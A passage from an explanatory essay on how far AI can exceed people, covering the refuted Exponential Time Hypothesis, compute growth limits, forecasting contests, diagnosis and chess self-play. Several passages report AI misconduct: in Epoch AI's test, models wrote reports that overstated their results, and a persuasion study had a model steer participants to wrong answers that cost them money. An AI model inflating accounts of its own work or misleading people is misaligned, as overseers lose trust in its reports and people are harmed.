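and even count the solutions. The exponent still grows with *n*, but ever more slowly in proportion to it, and that is enough to refute ETH. "Ever more slowly" is generous, though. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the factor that multiplies *n* equals 1 when *n* is about 65,000. It falls to one half only when *n* reaches 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>.

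Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm has no practical use as it stands. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before the algorithm beats the best older methods. In an easy case, with one condition per variable, his improvements lowered the figure from 2<sup>33,858</sup> conditions to about 2<sup>420</sup>, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, his estimate is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Better constants won't make the algorithm practical, because he proved that a broad class of similar algorithms, including Anthropic's, can't beat the older methods on problems with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables. OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical, since Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries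 every combination on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

The refutation did change theory. Many proofs had the form "if ETH is true, this problem needs at least so much time", and they no longer establish anything about the problem, although their conclusions may still be true. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the new algorithms do not refute. They show that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>*n*<sup>1−ε</sup></sup> steps, for any fixed ε above zero. Many of the old lower bounds still follow from this conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents. For instance, ETH implied that finding a route through every point of a flat network takes about 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps or more. The older conjecture replaces √*n* with *n* raised to a power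 just below one half. With a million points and a power of 0.49, the exponent drops from 1,000 to about 870, which still means far too many steps to carry out.

Other hard problems did not all become easier either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists some that do inherit faster algorithms, such as finding the largest set of points in a network with no links between them. But when a solution must form one connected piece, a natural translation into 3-SAT needs about *n* log *n* variables instead of *n*, and the extra factor cancels the gain. Computational Complexity makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. P versus NP also remains open.

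Complexity limits can be weaker in practice than they sound, because they describe the worst case. Engineers routinely solve large 3-SAT problems with conflict-driven clause learning, which exploits the structure of the problems that actually come up. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method. He also asks what a proof that P equals NP would let us do, apart from breaking codes, that we can't already do with other methods.

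Many people had believed in ETH. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier about similar conjectures. The first reason it gives for believing them is that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, which the draft concedes isn't mathematical evidence. It is evidence about what those people could find, so a forecaster who treated ETH as a fixed limit on machines was indirectly using human performance as a yardstick. The halting problem is different because it has been proved unsolvable. The belief that P and NP differ falls between the two. It has no proof, but a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would make every problem in NP easy, which many experts find hard to believe.

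OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the open problems it was given during that autumn's wave of mathematical results, as Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). None of those solutions brought P versus NP any closer.

### Waiting for the world

Thinking faster doesn't speed up every process. A trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years, and concrete takes just as long to set. Simulations can replace some experiments, but only where someone already understands the system well enough to simulate it.

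A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on thinking, and a machine thinks *s* times as fast as people do, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking takes half the time in a research project and experiments take the rest, infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed, and if thinking takes nine tenths of the time, the limit is tenfold. This limit applies only to gains from faster thinking. A more intelligent machine might also need fewer experiments, or run many at once. Still, the limit suggests that AI will speed up mathematics more than medicine, which depends more on experiments.

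Even the best possible predictor makes errors when the outcome is partly random. Statisticians call the error that remains irreducible error. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who randomly guesses heads on 60% of tosses will be wrong 48% of the time. The best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is still wrong 40% of the time. A superintelligence could therefore reduce the random guesser's error by eight percentage points, but no further.

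Many systems that matter to people are chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties about them grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, use this to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling. If the uncertainty doubles every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(Δ/δ)

days, where δ is the initial error and Δ the largest error one can tolerate. Say the error doubles daily and starts at a thousandth of the tolerable size. The forecast then lasts about 10 days. To get 20 days, one has to measure a thousand times more precisely, and to get 30, a million times. Better instruments run into quantum uncertainty eventually, and no amount of thought recovers what nobody measured. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of detailed weather forecasts at about 10 days, after which one does better by looking up the usual weather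 for the time of year. They think parts of human behaviour may be chaotic too, which would make it harder for an AI system to manipulate someone precisely over a long period.

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, sets out the strongest version of the argument against machines far above the human level, which he finds in Anderson and in Lawrence. They argue that extra intelligence brings little benefit past a certain point, because the number of possible futures grows so fast that looking slightly further ahead takes exponentially more resources. Sotala accepts that the limits are real. But a limit on prediction doesn't mean that people are anywhere near it, and he concludes from research on expertise that AI could still improve substantially on people, both in simulating what might happen and in recognising patterns.

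Sotala has the stronger argument, at least in general. Weather forecasts improved for decades even though weather is chaotic. Doing well also often requires little prediction. Heninger and Johnson's essay gives the example of pinball, in which the ball's path soon becomes unpredictable. Readers responded that a good player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it instead of calculating its path. Another reader imagined an AI system equivalent to 10 trillion clever people working together at a hundred times human speed. Such a system would be far ahead of us, though not omniscient.

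Steering, however, requires continual monitoring and correction. The argument from chaos is therefore strongest where nobody can intervene again, as in a plan that depends on the exact state of a market or a war two years from now. On such tasks, people and superintelligent machines might perform more similarly than their abilities elsewhere would suggest.

### Brakes on growth

The softest limits are the ones that developers run into first. The elevenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) depends heavily on chips, spending and algorithms all keeping up their pace. Over ten years the differences become enormous:

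| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and algorithms | 11.25 | 32 billion |
| The same, with algorithms at 6 instead of 3 | 22.5 | 33 trillion |
| Chips and algorithms only | 4.5 | 3.4 million |
| Chips and spending only | 3.75 | 550,000 |
| Chips only | 1.5 | 58 |

The hardware figures agree well with other evidence. Chips and spending together give a factor of 3.75 a year, and the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Progress in algorithms is harder to estimate. The factor of 3 comes largely from measuring how much less computation it now takes to match AlexNet's 2012 result, and reaching an old result with less computation isn't quite the same as making a new one possible. Later work on a wider range of benchmarks suggests a factor of 6. The newest figures that Genewein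 and colleagues cite show the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falling about 13-fold a year, but price cuts also reflect competition between sellers, so this probably overstates the technical gain.

Of the three factors, spending is the one that can't keep growing at its current rate. At 2.5 times a year, $100 billion becomes about $10 trillion after five years and $950 trillion after ten, several times the output of the world economy. If spending grew at this rate for three more years and then stayed flat, while chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, effective compute would grow about 53-million-fold in ten years instead of 32-billion-fold. Even that is optimistic, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and with less new hardware they would probably find fewer improvements.

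Electricity sets a similar limit. The training run of 100,000 chips in the previous section drew 70 megawatts. If chips become more energy-efficient only as fast as they become cheaper, power use grows in step with spending. Training would need about 7 gigawatts after five years, the output of around seven large nuclear reactors, and after ten years it would need more power than the United States uses on average.

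The supply of text is another limit. A common rule is to increase the size of the model and its training data in equal proportion, so four times the computation requires twice the data. Llama 3.1 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, and if that amount doubled every year, it would reach about 500 trillion in 2029. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Developers could turn to images and video, or have models generate their own data through simulation and practice. But today's models risk getting worse when they train on their own output. Models that teach themselves also need some way to check their answers, so the method works better in some fields than in others.

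A shortfall in effective compute would hurt capabilities less than the table might suggest. Under the invented scaling law from the first section, each tenfold increase in effective compute halves the part of the loss that a developer can still reduce. Growth by a factor of 32 billion gives about 10.5 halvings and growth by a factor of 53 million gives 7.7, so a developer with 600 times less effective compute loses fewer than three halvings. Existing abilities would also keep spreading even if the frontier stopped advancing. If the cost of running a given model falls only fourfold a year, a job that takes $1 billion of computation today will cost about $1,000 in ten years.

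Finally, research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That means the number of researchers had to grow by about 7% a year for some four decades just to keep progress steady. The factor of 1.5 for chips therefore rests on the assumption that research effort keeps growing.

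AI systems might supply that effort, since developers can copy them. If better AI then speeds up the research that produces better AI, each doubling could take less time than the last. If the first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, the total never exceeds four years, which on paper means infinite growth in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues expect real growth to level off well before that, as it does in other finite systems. Where it would level off depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Outsiders can't currently measure either rate well, partly because the leading companies don't publish how fast their algorithms are improving.

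## Direct comparisons of people and AI systems

Physics and logic allow machines to become far more capable than people. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI systems to far outperform people in relatively few kinds of real work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they hold this view while accepting that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

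Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans hardly differ biologically from their ancestors before technology, but better knowledge and tools allow them to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

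In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that people calculate slowly. This is decisive in chess, so a player who works with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few real tasks require long, fast calculations. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people stay in charge of the whole system. In many other areas, they argue, performance is limited mainly by irreducible error, which comes from chance, and people are already close to that limit.

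Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that the predictions need to be more precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration or limited patience.

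### What a perfect forecaster would score

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error a better forecaster could remove. For events with a true probability of 80%, a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The expected squared error is 0.17 for someone who says 70% and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

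If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than one who says 80%. Luck easily hides a difference that small, because the 80% forecaster's score on a single question is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The expected gap between the two forecasters' average scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 250 such questions.

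The "true" probability also depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose polls give a candidate an 80% chance of winning, but reading the local newspapers for a month would move that estimate to 90% four times in five and to 40% one time in five. Reading them would then lower the average irreducible error from 0.16 to 0.12.

A fast reader can do more research in the same time, which weakens the claim that speed rarely matters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Few people would do that much research for one forecast in a contest.

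### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, runs one of the most careful comparisons. In spring 2026 it gave 297 questions to 173 AI forecasting bots. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so the bots couldn't copy them. It then picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. It combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

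On a yes-or-no question, the teams' head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table lists the scores for all six seasons from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals considered 80% likely.

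| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The bots made no clear progress for four seasons and then nearly closed the gap within a year. If the two teams were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one in summer 2026 would appear about 93% of the time, though this doesn't prove that they are equal. In spring the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or from 76% to 82% on the scale in the last column, and Metaculus warned readers not to mistake the result for a tie.

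Individual professionals are still ahead of individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. A bot team's score also depends on which bots are in it. All 274 summer bots together scored −12.08, about as badly as the top ten bots had in 2024. Every question resolves within a few months, so the contest can't show whether people or bots are better at forecasting the next decade.

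AI systems have done better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that they took the top two places in September 2026. No AI system had won before. But entrants accumulate points over many questions, so diligence counts as well as skill. De Neufville calls such cups "exhibition results". *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 cup, and also 37th of the 51 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it had therefore answered that many too, which is much easier for a program than for someone with a job.

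### Superforecasters and market prices

ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the unusually accurate forecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified. On its scale, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 and an infallible one scores 100. The economist Tim Harford (2026) gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

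A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. That would be the best possible if every event had a true probability of 89%, but poor if a well-informed person could have been 99% sure of each one. So one can't tell from the score alone how near the superforecasters are to the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) similarly argues that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so one can only compare forecasters with each other.

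The comparison with superforecasters is also rather loose, because they answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the difference grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but these are fair objections.

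Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. GPT-4.5 was given these prices, and its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had improved on the price. Of 527 forecasters, human and AI, 442 did worse, and none demonstrably did better. The two that came closest were an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median.

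The test doesn't establish that market prices are already close to the irreducible error. With 527 forecasters, a few will beat the price by luck, and correcting for this can hide a real but small advantage. Good Judgment also claims that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the bank did cut rates. One correct forecast proves little, but if the longer record holds up, it is possible to forecast these decisions more accurately than the market does.

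### Whether a tie marks the ceiling

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a research group that expects much faster progress. It accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place that limit at the human level. It also doubts that there is a single human level, because the best person in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. The paper adds that someone writing about the limits of forecasting would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. It compares taking today's best as the limit to seeing the fastest sprinter run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

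The history shows that people would have set the limit too low in the past. It doesn't show how much room for improvement is left, because a field also keeps breaking its own records when it approaches a limit in ever smaller steps. The AI Futures Project calls forecasting a well-chosen example and concedes that the remaining room may not be large.

Both sides would expect AI systems to match people at some point. They disagree about whether AI systems will then stay at that level, because people are already at the ceiling, or go on to surpass them. We can't yet tell which from the Metaculus scores, because the change from spring to summer was well within what chance could produce and two seasons are too few to establish a plateau.

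The size of the teams' disagreements is more informative. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The width of the confidence interval implies that the teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question, which is the difference between giving the eventual outcome an 80% chance and giving it about 67%. Two such forecasts can't both be the best estimate the available information allowed, so at least one team made avoidable errors.

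Averaging the forecasts removes some of these errors. If one forecaster says 70% and another says 90% for an event with a true probability of 80%, each expects a Brier score of 0.17, while their average gets 0.16. In general, the average beats the mean of the two scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. For 80% and 67%, that is only about 0.004. So the best people and the best bots probably both have room to improve, but the improvement one can detect this way is small. (It is a minimum, because averaging does nothing about mistakes that both teams make.)

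Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, but a tie is weak evidence for their explanation of it. In preliminary ForecastBench results from July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from data series such as stock prices, a hint that AI systems may outperform human forecasters. But doing well on such questions mostly requires looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before, and the human scores date from 2024.

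Some professional forecasts are clearly far from the limit of accuracy. In a test the journalist Jeff John Roberts describes in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (2026), the start-up Samaya beat Wall Street's estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50. If the two were equally good and the results independent, Samaya would win at least 40 times in only about one in 84,000 such tests. But Wall Street's estimates are easy to beat. Companies like to announce earnings above expectations, so they have good reason to talk analysts' estimates down beforehand, and even a crude rule that adds a little to every estimate might do well. Samaya's success may reflect analysts' incentives more than the limits of human thought.

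AI systems forecast other things badly. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions built from 4,760 scientific events. Given four options, GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance correctly 79% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. However, it did hardly any better on events from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. This suggests that the wording and narrowness of the questions explain part of the failure. Wu and colleagues compared the models only with each other, so nobody knows how well scientists would have done.

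Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is *if* a certain party wins an election. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the AI Futures Project's reply, says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts. AI's parity with human forecasters in contests therefore applies only to the kinds of questions that contests ask, and not to forecasts about AI itself, which have a separate track record.

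### Persuasion with something at stake

Narayanan and Kapoor specify persuasion *against a person's own interest* because participants in many experiments lose nothing by being persuaded. They discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), in which some participants only said whether they believed a claim after talking with a model, while others decided whether to give a £20 bonus to charity. People give to charity of their own accord, so a model's success at this is weak evidence that it could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

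Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a better test in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Participants took an online quiz that paid them for correct answers, while chatting with a persuader who argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either a person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model persuaded participants more often than the human persuaders did, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Participants it steered towards wrong answers earned less as a result.

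This is some evidence against the prediction, because a model from 2024 was already better than motivated people at getting strangers to lose money. But the sums were small, and the participants didn't know that following the advice would cost them anything. The model misled them about a fact rather than persuading them to accept a loss they could foresee. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, while the prediction is about trained people. A proper test would compare a model with professional salespeople or fraudsters, with serious losses at stake, but few ethics committees would allow it.

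Irreducible error is also harder to define for persuasion than for forecasting, where the limit is chance. Persuasion is limited by another person's resistance, and nobody has a formula for the best possible result. The AI Futures Project asks whether someone who had only ever seen their native village could have predicted a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan. The question is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone could be much more persuasive than Jobs or Reagan.

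### Diagnosis

The gap between people and machines is much larger in medical diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

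The system got 83% of the hard cases right, so at least 47 points of the physicians' 64% error rate were avoidable in principle, and the physicians were far from the irreducible error. That error is probably lower in diagnosis than in forecasting, because the patient already has the disease and the right tests can usually reveal it. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't mention diagnosis, and they did allow that AI could far outperform people at some tasks, but diagnosis is a far more important exception than chess.

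The physicians' score depends heavily on what the experimenters let them use. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of the same system by Nori and colleagues, physicians had no access to outside sources and got 20% right. The studies may differ in other ways too, so reference materials may not explain the whole increase to 36%. In a hospital, a generalist with a baffling patient would also call a specialist. The gap was still 33 points in the emergency cases, which partly answers this objection. But simulated patients never forget symptoms or refuse tests, and a correct diagnosis on paper doesn't show that real patients would recover more often.

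Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a physician who uses the system might also score 83% or more, because they compare AI with people who have AI. That comparison is sensible for thinking about who holds power in a hospital, but it makes the claim about intelligence almost impossible to test, because every improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in its user. By the same reasoning, a beginner with a chess program is as good at chess as the program. The AI Futures Project makes fun of such arguments by citing a 2017 paper that uses them to argue that no machine can be larger than a human, for instance because a human standing on top of a train is in some sense larger than the train.

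### Inventing a training method

People did far better than AI systems in a test by Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). The researchers asked two models to invent a method for training AI that would work as well as a recent one developed by people, which neither model had seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

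No human researcher took the test under the same conditions. The benchmark was a published success, so it leaves out researchers who spent the same amount on ideas that didn't work. With the models' budget, most researchers might have achieved 2% or less. The results therefore show that the models fell short of a recent human success, but not that they were worse than a typical researcher. The results also concern only one method. The test is hard to repeat because newer models may have read about the answer, so each new round needs a human invention that isn't yet in the training data.

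In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

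The comparisons only partly fit this division. Diagnosis has verifiable answers, and the AI system did very well. An experiment can also measure how much a new training method helps, but the models in Epoch AI's test did badly. The resources each attempt uses and the number of ideas a system has to search through probably matter too. A proof checker can reject a thousand bad proofs using almost no resources, while testing each bad training method uses up part of the budget.

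Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now mainly argue that the pace at which people and organisations change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly AI's effects arrive. The 2025 essay also argued that adoption would be slow, but that argument does not depend on AI's capabilities levelling off near the human level. Hospitals could take years to adopt a system that diagnoses twice as well as their physicians, but the delay would not make the system less capable.

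## How a system can come to exceed the people it learned from

Language models learn medicine mostly from what doctors and researchers have written, yet an AI system diagnosed hard cases far more accurately than physicians did. A pupil who only copies a teacher should at best match the teacher, but AI systems can surpass the people they learned from in several ways. Averaging and pooling only refine or combine what people already know, while search and practice can discover things that nobody knew.

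### Open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that a machine far above the human level would have to be open-ended, and they give the word a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be designs, proofs, game strategies or anything else, and an observer tries to predict them. After seeing the first *t* artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

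- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a still later artifact *T*′ with *E*[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > *E*[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is on its way.
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, *E*[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < *E*[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict.

Suppose a program designs one bridge a month, and each design keeps every feature of the last and adds one that an engineer watching it would not have thought of. If the loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the number of features of design *T* that she fails to predict after seeing *t* designs, then ℓ(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*. After three designs, she will miss two features of the fifth and seven of the tenth, so the sequence is novel. After eight designs, she will miss only two features of the tenth, so it is also learnable.

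Television static isn't open-ended, because an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and after that nothing gets harder to predict. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels is always new, but it isn't open-ended either, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a mouse, an engineering student and a superintelligent alien look at a series of aircraft designs, and only the student finds them both new and instructive.

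Some dull processes, such as a random walk, also count as open-ended under this definition. If someone flips a coin every minute and steps left or right accordingly, the expected squared error of the best forecast of their position is *T* − *t*, just as with the bridges. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose a loss that captures what is interesting. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the definition alone whether the artifacts are worth having.

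A process can also be open-ended only for a while. DeepMind's AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training. Then the novelty began to level off, because both the tasks and the agent's network were too limited.

If a system is open-ended, nobody can predict its later products in detail. It may still be possible to predict the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of chess programs, which we know will beat us though we can't say with which moves. On the Elo rating scale, a player who is *d* points stronger has an expected score of

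1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

so a program 700 points above a grandmaster should score about 98%. A grandmaster who could guess each of its moves half the time would have about a one in a trillion chance of guessing 40 in a row.

Chess makes this easy because the rules define what counts as winning. With a general-purpose system, a forecaster has to pick the result in advance, such as a benchmark score, and the forecast then leaves out every ability that nobody thought to measure. Learnability also helps in another way, because short forecasts, revised often, can work on a process that can't be predicted far ahead. In the bridge example, next month's design holds one surprise and next year's holds twelve.

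### Outvoting the teachers

A system that only imitates people can outperform them if there are many of them and they make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models, with 50 million weights each, to continue the written records of online games, without giving them a board, the rules or any ratings. Three models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The first two both reached a rating of around 1500. For the first, that is a lead of about 500 points over the best players in its training data, which corresponds to an expected score of about 95% against them.

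The trick lies in how one picks the moves. Such a model gives each move a probability, roughly the share of players who would make it in that position. If the model plays moves at those rates, it plays like a random member of the crowd, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting it then can't outperform its best teacher. Lowering the "temperature" τ changes this. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Say 40% of players find the good move and 20% fall for each of three blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the good move 40% of the time. At 0.5, it does so

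0.4<sup>2</sup> / (0.4<sup>2</sup> + 3 × 0.2<sup>2</sup>) = 57%

of the time, and close to zero it does so always. In effect the players vote on every move.

The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. That makes sense, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players make different blunders.

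The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500 itself. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in its training games. As an explanation, they suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player isn't just random error. A majority vote among 1500 players can't correct the mistakes that most of them share. Zhang and colleagues also note that a model's ability to remove errors isn't evidence that it could find solutions beyond any human expert.

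A model can be much more accurate than any of the experts it learned from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of them. A model trained on what these experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The right answer was typically the most common one, because about 20 experts gave it while the other 80 were spread over many different wrong answers.

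### Pooling what no one person knows

People also know different things. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses this to argue that a system trained to imitate humans need not stay at the human level. Developers train such a system on nearly everything people have written, so it can plan with broader knowledge than any individual has. It can also use fast search and other software.

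Abreu and colleagues also tested pooling. They divided their facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each simulated expert only 1% or 10% of the total. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy when the experts wrote mainly about what they knew, but accuracy fell when they strayed from their subjects.

Combining facts was much harder than collecting them. Suppose one expert knows who directed a film and another knows who that director's mother is, but nobody knows both. A model with a billion weights correctly answered 34% of questions like "Who is the mother of the film's director?", although it had learned nearly all the separate facts. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. When the model first wrote out the connecting fact (here, the director's name), its accuracy rose to over 60%.

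Joining separate pieces of knowledge can amount to a discovery. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected research on how fish oil affects the blood with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and proposed fish oil as a treatment. A model trained on both literatures could in principle make thousands of such connections, though the facts would still come from people. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model learns to do something that none of its sources could do even in part.

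### Learning from one's own search

Search gives a system something better than people to imitate. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from nothing but the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats the same steps millions of times:

1. The program looks ahead through many possible continuations. The network's probabilities determine which ones it explores, and the estimates determine how it rates the positions they lead to.
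2. It plays a move that this search favours, which is usually better than the network's first guess, and carries on against itself until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess moves towards the search's choice, and its estimate towards the actual result.
4. The next search starts from the improved network and wastes less time on bad moves.

AlphaGo Zero, a slightly earlier program that played only Go, shows how much each part contributes. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After a longer training run, it reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, so search added more than 2,000 points. Training had taught the network much of what search found, so even without search it was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the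 European champion.

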